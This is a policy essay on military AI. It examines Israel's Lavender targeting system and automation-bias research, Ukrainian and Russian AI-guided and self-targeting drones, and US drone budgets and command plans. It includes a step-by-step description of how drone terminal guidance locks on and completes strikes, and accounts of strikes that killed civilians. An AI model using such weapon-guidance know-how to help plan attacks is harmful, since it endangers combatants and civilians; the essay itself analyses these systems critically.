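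The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered most. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, Kingsley reports, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilians, but rarely ten or more. The order of October 7 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a rank-and-file fighter at home.

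The table shows the largest number of non-militants that 1,000 strikes on suspected junior militants could kill under the rules if 10% of the suspects were wrongly identified.

| Limit per strike | Reviewers catch no errors | Reviewers catch every error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 civilians | 20,100 | 18,000 |
| 5 civilians | 5,100 | 4,500 |

These figures are maximums, and most strikes would kill fewer people. But even with perfect review, the loose limit permits more than three times as many deaths as the strict limit does with no review. If the debate is only about whether someone checked the name, most of the harm can go undiscussed.

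An officer applying the limit also needs to know how many people are in the house. The army often estimated this by dividing Gaza into 620 sectors and comparing phone use in each with its level before the war. If phone use had fallen by three quarters, officers assumed that three quarters of the people in each building had left. On November 16, 2023, the army hit a house on the edge of Gaza City. It told Kingsley that it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. If a quarter of the neighborhood's residents remained, the method would have predicted four people there, and an officer applying the 20-civilian limit in good faith could have approved the strike. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people in the house, because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 of them died.

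The third of these general decisions reduced the number of sources needed to confirm a target's identity from two to one, and sometimes to none. Commanders could not easily make up for the weaker rule when approving targets. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, and one doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew.

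International humanitarian law requires officers to judge whether each attack is proportionate, and the IDF says its officers do this for every target. Abraham's sources said a fixed limit replaced that judgment. If so, an officer could follow the order and still break the law. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), conclude that Lavender violates humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and warned that their faulty data and inexact approximations put Israeli forces at risk of violating it.

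Ben Daniel goes further and argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The order of events makes that doubtful for the opening weeks. The 20-civilian order came on the first day, about two weeks before the reported permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. In the first five days, by the army's count, half of its 2,687 targets were what it called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which can be found without an AI score. His argument is stronger for the weeks that followed. By November 10 the army had hit 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day. In 2014, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the air force hit 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value after three weeks.

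By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed, and nobody has established what share of them died in strikes that began with an AI recommendation.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Long before Lavender, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described this problem in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that when time is short and conditions change, software should leave people an active part in the decision, because otherwise they tend to accept its answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

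The laboratory evidence at the time was already strong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that monitored the instruments. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events that mattered, while those with it noticed only 59% of the same events when it failed to report them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed that it was wrong. Students in a simulator are a poor stand-in for intelligence officers, but both had a mostly reliable machine and could find contradicting evidence if they looked.

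Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a task much like the aircraft identification in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. How the researchers described the adviser's competence also mattered. Because the samples were representative of the general public, the results are more convincing evidence about people in general but weak evidence about professionals.

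The West Point study is closer to a military setting. If its participants had reviewed the 3,700 wrong entries and followed wrong advice as often as they did in the easier rounds, the cadets would have let through about 310 and the young members of the public about 670. The comparison is rough, because a silhouette is much easier to judge than a person's loyalties. But the cadets had even less time than B, and they did well because the evidence was in front of them.

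*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, shows how readily people can defer to a machine when deciding whether to kill. In two experiments, more than 500 people watched a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. They had seen pictures of civilians harmed in drone strikes beforehand, so that they would take the task seriously.

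Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to the reported Lavender check, because people had to judge the advice without seeing the evidence again. However, no real army would use an adviser that guesses at random, and nobody died as a result of the answers.

Expertise and time don't remove the effect. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors had more than an hour and could ignore the chatbot. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. Diagnosis on paper has little in common with bombing, but none of the targeting experiments tested trained professionals working in their own field, as this one did.

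None of these experiments tested working targeting officers on real files over a twelve-hour shift, with a commander demanding more targets. Most of these differences would make real performance worse, but experience would improve it, since an analyst who has studied the same neighborhood for years may notice things that no student could.

### Safeguards against a rubber stamp

A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write and enforce, because the software can lock the approval button until the time has passed. It would do little on its own, since the cadets caught most wrong advice in ten seconds and an officer who can only listen for a male voice will learn no more in ten minutes. A minimum time helps if the officer has something to read and must record what it was.

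A second, independent source fits the evidence better. Suppose each source exposes 80% of wrong names. Of 3,700 wrong names, 740 would remain after a check against one source and 148 after a check against two. This assumes that the sources fail for different reasons. If both depend on the same phone, the second adds almost nothing, just as the Patriot crew in 2003 learned nothing new by rechecking a missing radio reply that the computer had already counted. An overheard conversation about a man's role in Hamas would be independent of his score, but his membership of a WhatsApp group wouldn't be if the score already includes it. Israel had a two-source rule before the war but lacked a way to stop commanders from dropping it when they most wanted to.

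Displaying uncertainty could help commanders who don't know that a finding came from an algorithm, and labelling such findings would cost almost nothing. Showing only a percentage is riskier. Lavender already produced scores, and some officers took its general accuracy rate as a reason not to check individual targets. One told Abraham that even without knowing whether the machine was right, "you know that statistically it’s fine". A display would be more useful if it listed the evidence for and against each name and the age of each item. Kingsley describes a strike on a money changer that went ahead seven hours after anyone had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

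Limits on volume address the cause of rushed reviews. On October 8 the high command capped the number of civilians that all strikes combined could endanger at 500 a day, then removed the cap two days later. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota to reach. A better cap would be based on the hours reviewers have. Three hundred people working eight hours a day have 2,400 hours, which at 430 strikes a day is more than five hours per target. Even if only a third of them did reviews, each target could have had nearly two hours. This suggests that most of the burden comes from candidates whom the army never attacks. The army could leave the long list unreviewed and require a full check before adding any name to the tracking software. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to that software on his own initiative because the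 number of attacks had dropped.

The army would also have to stop rewarding staff for the number of targets they propose. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. Displays and time limits are unlikely to stay effective for long under that pressure.

Of these measures, only audits would show whether the others work. A team could take a random sample of approved strikes every week, investigate each one from scratch, and report the errors to somebody outside the unit. It could also plant files of people known to be civilians in the review queue and count how many the analysts approve, much as airports test baggage screeners with false images of weapons. If analysts approved 45 out of 50 planted files, the army would learn within a day that its check was failing, without anyone being killed, provided the system blocked those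 files from going any further.

According to 11 officers involved in choosing targets, Israel's reviews after a strike rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so officers had almost no way to learn whether their estimates were accurate. The Israeli military told the Times that a panel was investigating the circumstances of hundreds of strikes.

Training is worth having, mostly for people who currently get none. But the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given bad advice, and the nine-country experiment suggests a short introduction to AI could make people trust it more. Practice on files that contain known errors would probably teach more than a lecture on how the software works.

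### Would people do better on their own?

Defenders of these systems point out that people choosing targets without AI also make mistakes. B. said that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The military told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the human process more accurate. Faster analysis can also leave more time for checking, if commanders use it that way.

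A fair test would compare Lavender's 10% error rate with the error rate of real analysts choosing the same kind of targets. Before the war, analysts spent much of their time on senior commanders, who are few and well documented. The same analysts might have done much worse than Lavender at picking out junior fighters from 2.3 million people.

A proper test would give the same set of files, including some on people known to be civilians, to three groups: analysts without the software, analysts with the software and a 20-second check, and analysts with the software and two independent sources. All three would use the same definition of a militant. The army would then need to know each group's number of wrong names for every correct one and its total number of wrong names. The total matters because software can produce far more names. If people working by hand produced 50 targets a year and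 got 20% of them wrong, they would make ten mistakes, while a system with half that error rate and 37,000 names would make 3,700. The system would also find far more real militants, but an accuracy test can't show whether that is worth the additional mistakes, because that depends on the purpose of the war.

Only parts of such a comparison are public, and they don't favor the software. An internal audit found that some of the army's language tools misread Arabic slang, and two people told the Post that another audit had found one tool less accurate than a human officer. Both findings concern parts of the system, not Lavender's final list.

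The human analysts the software is compared with may also be getting weaker. Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, about 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Two former senior commanders blame the focus on AI for part of the failure to foresee Hamas's attack. An experienced analyst had found the plans for it but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The two former commanders may be speaking out of resentment toward the officers who replaced their way of working. But an army that loses its Arabic speakers will find it harder to do the job without the software or notice when the software is wrong.

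## Ukraine's drones: autonomy to replace a jammed radio link

A Ukrainian drone pilot sees the target on video, while an Israeli officer checking a name from Lavender might have had only a phone recording. The pilot can also turn the drone away at any point before impact, but both the video and the control depend on a radio link. Jamming often breaks that link near the front, so Ukraine and Russia now both use software that can finish the attack without the pilot.

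The weapon is usually a *first-person-view* (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera that carries explosives into its target. The pilot watches the camera's video and controls every movement by hand. Most of these attacks fail. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains why, drawing on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials.

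The main reason is jamming, which means drowning out a radio signal with stronger noise on the same frequencies. Russian troops carry portable jammers that protect the 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment, so the link tends to fail just as the drone begins its final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, and a truck driving at 64 kilometers per hour covers 36 to 53 meters in that time.

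Ukraine is also short of people. Russia has far more soldiers, and flying an FPV drone well takes many hours of practice. Investing in AI guidance therefore addresses both the loss of the radio link and the shortage of skilled pilots.

### How terminal guidance works

*Terminal guidance* is software that flies a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. CSIS describes two Ukrainian products in detail, the VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law. Taken together, they work roughly like this:

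1. The pilot enters a PIN code before the flight, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies toward the target area by video. If jamming starts early, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
3. The pilot searches an enlarged part of the picture and decides what to attack.
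4. The pilot flips a switch, and the software puts a red box around the object and locks on to it.
5. One algorithm follows the object from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps correcting the outline of the target.
6. The link may now drop, but the drone carries on until it hits. If the link survives, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone toward a weak spot, such as a tank's thinnest armor.

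*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes The Fourth Law testing its drone in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot locked on to a moving car, then let go of the control stick. The software flies the drone for the last 500 meters. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use this drone.

The technology is cheap because it performs a narrow task. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance and target locking among the predictable tasks that need little memory or processing power.

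### The choice that remains and the veto that disappears

With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses a particular vehicle and decides to attack it, so a human is in the loop for that decision. The Pentagon's directive would probably class the drone as semi-autonomous for the same reason. Once the link drops, the pilot can no longer call off the strike, so a human is out of the loop from then on.

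At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly 500 meters. In that time a soldier can climb out of the truck with raised hands, or a second car can pull up alongside. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away. The makers of ZIR, another Ukrainian module, say that it can lock on from one kilometer and fly by itself for up to three. At the same speed, a pilot without a link would be unable to call off the strike for between 36 seconds and almost two minutes.

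Weapons that can't be recalled are older than AI, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But without the software, the same jamming would often have made the drone crash or miss. With it, the drone can complete an attack that nobody can stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, and points out that they also leave humans unable to recall the weapon. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack. Such a rule wouldn't help much with a drone like this one, because the pilot can take a full minute to choose a target and still be unable to stop the drone during the next 18 seconds.

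The pilot's choice may also be getting weaker. A soldier quoted in a Radio Svoboda report (Мартищенко, *«Знайшов – уразив»*) was delighted that the AI could spot a target a kilometer away and draw a square around it when the pilot might not see it. A pilot who locks on to a square without recognizing what is inside has the same problem as an analyst who clicks through Maven's labels, but has less time.

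### Drones that choose their own targets

In a few drones, the software also finds the target, after a person gives it a place or an area and the kinds of object to attack. These are autonomous weapon systems, and both sides have tested them.

The earliest known Ukrainian case is a test near Bakhmut that drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described to New Scientist about two years later. According to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), which retells his account, the drones entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, and searched for and attacked targets by themselves. People later found wrecked vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Kokhanovskyi said the test never led to wider use, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). Without a link, no operator could watch what the drones attacked, so it's unclear from the wreckage whether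 they chose their targets well or even whether they did all the damage.

The best-documented Russian case killed civilians. On July 6, 2026, a small Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains how Ukrainian experts think it worked. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it was to choose the exact target itself, probably propane tanks. The experts' evidence was that:

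- the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator
- the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals
- the wreckage contained a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia
- the computer was unencrypted, and its code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack

The first three points show only that nobody was steering by radio. A drone that compares the ground with stored images and dives at a fixed point could look the same from outside. The code is much better evidence of target selection, but the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. The computers the Times photographed came from two other drones. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, nevertheless considers this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian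 deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

People chose the gas station and the software chose only what to hit there, although headlines called the drone "fully autonomous". The drone failed to get around a building and hit a wall, and there is no sign that it mistook one object for another. Whoever programmed the destination decided to attack a gas station in a city, where the drone would have blown up propane tanks if it had worked perfectly.

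| Late 2026 | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Software completes an attack on a target that a person chose | In wide use | In wide use |
| Software chooses the target | One combat test around 2024; tests in occupied Crimea in 2026 | Tests in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 |
| Reported deaths where software chose | Russian soldiers, by the drone maker's account; none reported in Crimea | Three civilians |

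*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) is right that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine, if tests count. There is no good public evidence that either army uses such weapons routinely.

The share of drones with terminal guidance is less clear. In 2024, 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought, or about 0.5%, were AI-enhanced. According to Breaking Defense, Bondar estimated in early 2025 that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance, though Ukraine had published no target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* gives the goal as 100% of the drones at the front. It reports more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use, but not the share of drones that have them.

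### What a hit costs

Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10% to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. CSIS estimates a success rate of 70% to 80% with autonomous guidance.

The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100. The last two rows of the table show the cost per hit if guidance works less well than claimed.

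| Drone | Share that hit | Cost per hit | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, typical pilot | 15% | $3,333 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary, skilled pilot | 40% | $1,250 | 2.5 |
| Guided, as claimed | 75% | $800 | 1.3 |
| Guided, but only 60% get as far as locking on | 45% | $1,333 | 2.2 |
| Guided, far below the claim | 25% | $2,400 | 4 |

These claims may well overstate how much guidance helps. They come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the product, rather than from a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without guidance. Pilots may save guided drones for clear days and large vehicles. It is unclear whether the 75% counts drones that never got near a target, which is the problem in the fourth row. CSIS's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because it describes guided drones as three to four times more likely to succeed, but an increase from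 15% to 75% is fivefold.

Even so, the investment makes sense at much lower hit rates. A $600 guided drone is cheaper per hit than a typical pilot's $500 drone if it hits more than 18% of the time. To be cheaper per hit than a skilled pilot's drone, it must hit more than 48% of the time, which is less certain.

Some hits also fail to destroy the target. Guided drones land within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, while an expert can aim for a tank's weak point. If an expert's hits destroyed the tank half the time and the software's hits a quarter of the time (both invented figures), each destroyed tank would cost $2,500 with the expert and $3,200 with the software.

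Ukraine lacks expert pilots, but soldiers can learn to use a guided drone in 30 minutes to a day. A crew that launches ten drones a day would score 1.5 hits at the typical hit rate and 7.5 at the rate claimed for guided drones. For an outnumbered army, that difference probably matters more than the cost. Results like these have also influenced American plans to buy cheap drones in bulk.

### Brave1 and the video from the front

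Ukraine's government set up Brave1 in 2023 to connect technology companies with the armed forces through grants, tests and introductions to units. Its online store, Brave1 Market, offers 46 AI products, including terminal guidance modules. Units can order equipment there directly, partly with points they earn for strikes confirmed on video, so a company whose module fails at the front can lose customers quickly.

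The points reward hits, so a pilot who turns away from a doubtful target earns nothing, much as Israeli analysts had little to gain from proposing fewer targets. But the video gives the ministry the records it would need to publish real hit rates.

Ukraine approves guidance modules separately from drones, following NATO standards, so the army can buy a better module without replacing its drones. However, fitting ZIR's module, which is the size of a bar of soap, to a new type of drone can take from several weeks to a month.

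The software also needs examples to learn from. The ministry gives Ukrainian defense companies access to Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models on 5 million labeled frames from the battlefield. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the military's system for sharing battlefield information. More than 100 companies use a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on intercepting aircraft and drones. Companies often use small datasets to train small models that run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

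According to the ministry, Avengers detects 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry hasn't said how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, a figure that would matter more for a drone that picks its own targets.

### What Ukraine requires of the operator

The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision to choose and engage a target. In the same document, it describes how a drone can continue its attack after jamming cuts the link. Both can be true only if the operator makes that decision at lock-on, after which it may be impossible to change.

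When CSIS published its study in early 2025, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon. Commanders broadly agreed that people should decide on engagements, but wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else. The operator's role therefore seems to depend mainly on official statements and military practice, which a government can change faster than a law. In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defense minister, disclosed that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

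Adding more autonomy wouldn't require much change to the equipment. The Fourth Law's plan starts with terminal guidance, then adds automatic bombing, automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic takeoff and landing. The company hopes that with the first three working together, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned the United Nations that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

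### Decoys, fog and trucks that keep moving

Both armies deploy inflatable tanks and fake guns. CSIS says AI can spot some decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. These can both be true, because a model may recognize older decoys but miss new ones. If a pilot locks on to a fake tank, terminal guidance will steer the drone into it. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the camera image, and an enemy who jams from farther away may cut the link before the pilot finds a target.

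Sources disagree on whether AI drones can hit moving targets. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 can strike vehicles traveling at up to 80 kilometers per hour. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones couldn't hit moving trucks yet. The demonstration for NPR suggests that the software can at least follow a car on a dirt road when nobody is jamming it and the driver cooperates.

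Neither side publishes how often its drones hit the wrong target. When the radio link drops, the pilot usually loses the video too, so nobody sees what the drone hit unless a second drone is watching. ZIR's software can distinguish civilian cars and minivans from military vehicles. That could help a drone avoid civilian vehicles, but soldiers at the front also drive civilian cars and minivans.

Soldiers could also come to depend on the guidance software. A soldier who learned to fly in a day can't take over manually when fog makes the software fail. CSIS found that drone schools increasingly teach both manual and AI-assisted flying, which uses up some of the training time the software was supposed to save.

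### Does jamming force full autonomy?

A drone that loses its radio link to Russian jamming doesn't have to choose its own target. With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the drone then acts alone. Supporters of battlefield AI in Ukraine argue that survival requires drones that choose their own targets, because jamming forces them to act alone. But terminal guidance falls short only when the link fails before the pilot can see a target, and there are other ways to deal with that.

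One way around jamming is to replace the radio with a cable. A fiber-optic drone unreels a glass fiber behind it that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio jamming has no effect on the fiber, and hills don't interrupt the picture. Both armies use these drones. The pilot chooses the target and can call off the attack until the moment of impact, which is more control than terminal guidance offers. But the weight of the spool leaves less for explosives or batteries, the drone can fly only as far as the fiber reaches, and the fiber can snag or break.

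| Method | What a person decides | Can a person call off the strike? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Target and flight path | While the link lasts | Jamming, hills, buildings |
| Relay drones or changing frequencies | Target and flight path | While the link lasts | Relays aren't always available |
| Fiber-optic cable | Target and flight path | Until impact, unless the fiber breaks | Weight, range, snagging |
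| Terminal guidance | Target | Not after the link drops | The pilot has to see the target first |
| Software that chooses | Place or area, and type of target | Not without a link | Nobody checks the particular target |

Long-range strikes don't require software that chooses targets either. Refineries and airfields don't move, so people select the target long before takeoff and the drone only has to navigate to it. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone has flown more than 1,250 kilometers to reach its targets, and one operator described receiving a 15-to-20-page mission plan that covers each flight minute by minute.

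That leaves targets that move or hide beyond the reach of a cable or a relay, such as supply trucks on a road 80 kilometers behind the front. A drone with no link has to choose among them by itself or leave them alone. Stopping those trucks would help Ukraine a great deal, but civilians use the same roads, and the drone would have to distinguish military trucks from civilian traffic without human supervision.

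The shortage of pilots is a better argument for full autonomy than jamming. A fiber-optic cable avoids radio jamming, but the drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight, and one person who launches twenty drones can't pick twenty targets in the same minute. Terminal guidance relieves part of the shortage by shortening pilot training, so Ukraine can gain a lot before it has to give up having people choose the targets.

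Autonomy is easiest to justify when it is used against Russia's Shahed attack drones, which are uncrewed and arrive in large numbers. The main danger, as with Patriot, is hitting a friendly aircraft. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022, so an interceptor that chooses its own targets has far fewer other aircraft to mistake for a Shahed than it would in peacetime.

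## The American drone build-up and China's response: investing to gain a lead

The United States is buying drones mainly for a possible war with China, most likely over Taiwan, whereas Ukraine builds them because Russia is already attacking it. The United States hopes to get far enough ahead that China never starts a war. The American build-up is therefore intended as a gap-creating investment, although much of the money would go to fixing weaknesses in the United States' own forces.

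### The Third Offset and Replicator

American planners use the word *offset* for an attempt to cancel out a rival's advantage with better technology. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies. From the 1970s it developed guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better sensors, which gave it a lead of roughly two decades. By 2014 China had accurate long-range missiles of its own. That November, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel began the search for a third offset, led by his deputy, Robert Work, who later approved Project Maven.

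Work sought an advantage through AI, including machines that could sort data faster than people, software to help commanders decide, and crewed aircraft that fought alongside uncrewed ones. The Pentagon's 2017 budget plan set aside about $18 billion for the Third Offset over five years. The name fell out of use after the change of administration in 2017, though Maven and some of the research continued. The strategy had set no target for the number of weapons to be delivered by a certain date, so nobody could show that it had failed.

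The Pentagon unveiled the Replicator initiative on August 28, 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), it aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. These systems were to be *attritable*, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said they would help overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass". China has more ships and missiles near Taiwan than the United States does, so Replicator was partly an attempt to catch up. "We wanted to fill gaps and create a more competitive marketplace," Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the unit that ran it, later told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the radio station WJBC.

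The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million a year on Replicator in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Press reports around the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds, not thousands. The trade site DroneXL (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders moved the program to Special Operations Command in late 2025 after it struggled to meet its targets. It also reports that the Journal had exposed several test failures. Reuters reported that during one Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. People familiar with the test blamed both software and human error.

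Delivering hundreds of drones in two years is useful and very fast by Pentagon standards, but a few hundred cheap drones would not last long against a fleet the size of China's. In 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month while other forces arrived. If he lost 500 drones a day, he would need 15,000 for that month.

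### A request for $54.6 billion

Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office.

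Some of the increase is a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including purchasing, training and maintenance, so nobody should expect 240 times as many drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6 billion of the money into five parts:

| Part | Request | What it would pay for |
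|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
| Defense against drones | $14.4 billion | Protection for more than 250 sites, interceptors, mobile defenses |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms, commercial transport |
| Software for working together | $4.5 billion | Control software, interfaces and tests with real systems |
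| People | $4.3 billion | Operators, planners, exercises and maintenance |

More than a quarter of the money would go to defending bases against other countries' drones, which is gap-filling investment. About 40% would go to purchases and shared software, the two parts most likely to give the United States an ability that China lacks. If they produced a lead, the logistics money would help sustain it, because drones have to be moved across the Pacific to be useful.

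### What Congress has approved

The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion of the $54.6 billion outside its ordinary budget, through *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said this route suited one-time increases and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

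*Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the White House wanted $350 billion for defense in the reconciliation bill, but House Republicans proposed $60 billion in July. Drones would get about $9 billion of the smaller sum if their share stayed the same. The House passed the budget resolution by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the midterm elections. On November 12, President Trump urged Senate Republicans to act before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

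Senate appropriators have offered a smaller but steadier sum. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG's work, spread across the armed services. Together with the roughly $1 billion that the Pentagon requested for DAWG in its ordinary budget, that would make about $4 billion, which is nearly 18 times what DAWG got in 2026 but only 7% of the Pentagon's full request.

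The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes a persuasive case for annual funding. It notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. When Congress misses its budget deadline and passes a stopgap, ordinary programs keep their funding but reconciliation programs are not extended. A one-time sum can buy a stock of drones, but it is a poor way to pay the people who fly and repair them. A factory owner will also hesitate to add a production line for a customer who may have no money the following year.

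### A command built around drones

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command, the usual model for such authorities, buys some of its own equipment and trains its own people, as the Army or Navy does, and also sends forces to fight.

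A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the new command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader who was running the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Their memo of November 30, which Vincent obtained, set these deadlines:

- December 4, 2026: send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics
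- December 31, 2026: confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service
- January 7, 2027: nominate a commander
- October 1, 2027: begin operating

A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar robotics command in its 2027 defense bill, but Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that the provision was "permissive, not mandatory" (Defense One, 2026). Start-up money is also uncertain because it is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

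Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, doubts that drones belong in one command. In an article carried by Common Dreams, he said that many robotic systems will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, so the services should spread them to the lowest levels. A small drone in an infantry squad is closer to a rifle than to a submarine, and nobody would create a separate command for rifles. A central office makes more sense for what the squads have to share, such as radio standards, control software and training data. Hegseth's plan may allow both, since each service would also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

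The frequent reorganization delays work, because staff have to change offices and contractors have to learn whom to call. The innovation unit ran Replicator in 2023, and Special Operations Command took it over in late 2025. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The new command would be the fourth arrangement in just over four years.

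The command could also weaken an outside check on safety. The Senate's version of the command would have "special test and evaluation authorities", according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). If those authorities let the command judge its own drones, the organization that most wants to field them would decide whether they work, while the Pentagon's independent test office is losing half its staff.

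### How the Pentagon decides what counts as a gap

From 2003 to 2025, a military service that wanted a major new weapon usually had to go through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, known as JCIDS. In outline, it worked like this:

1. Planners took a task from a war plan, such as stopping ships from crossing the Taiwan Strait.
2. They estimated how well existing forces could do it against the enemy that intelligence agencies expected.
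3. They recorded any shortfall as a capability gap.
4. They asked whether different training, tactics or bases could close the gap without new equipment.
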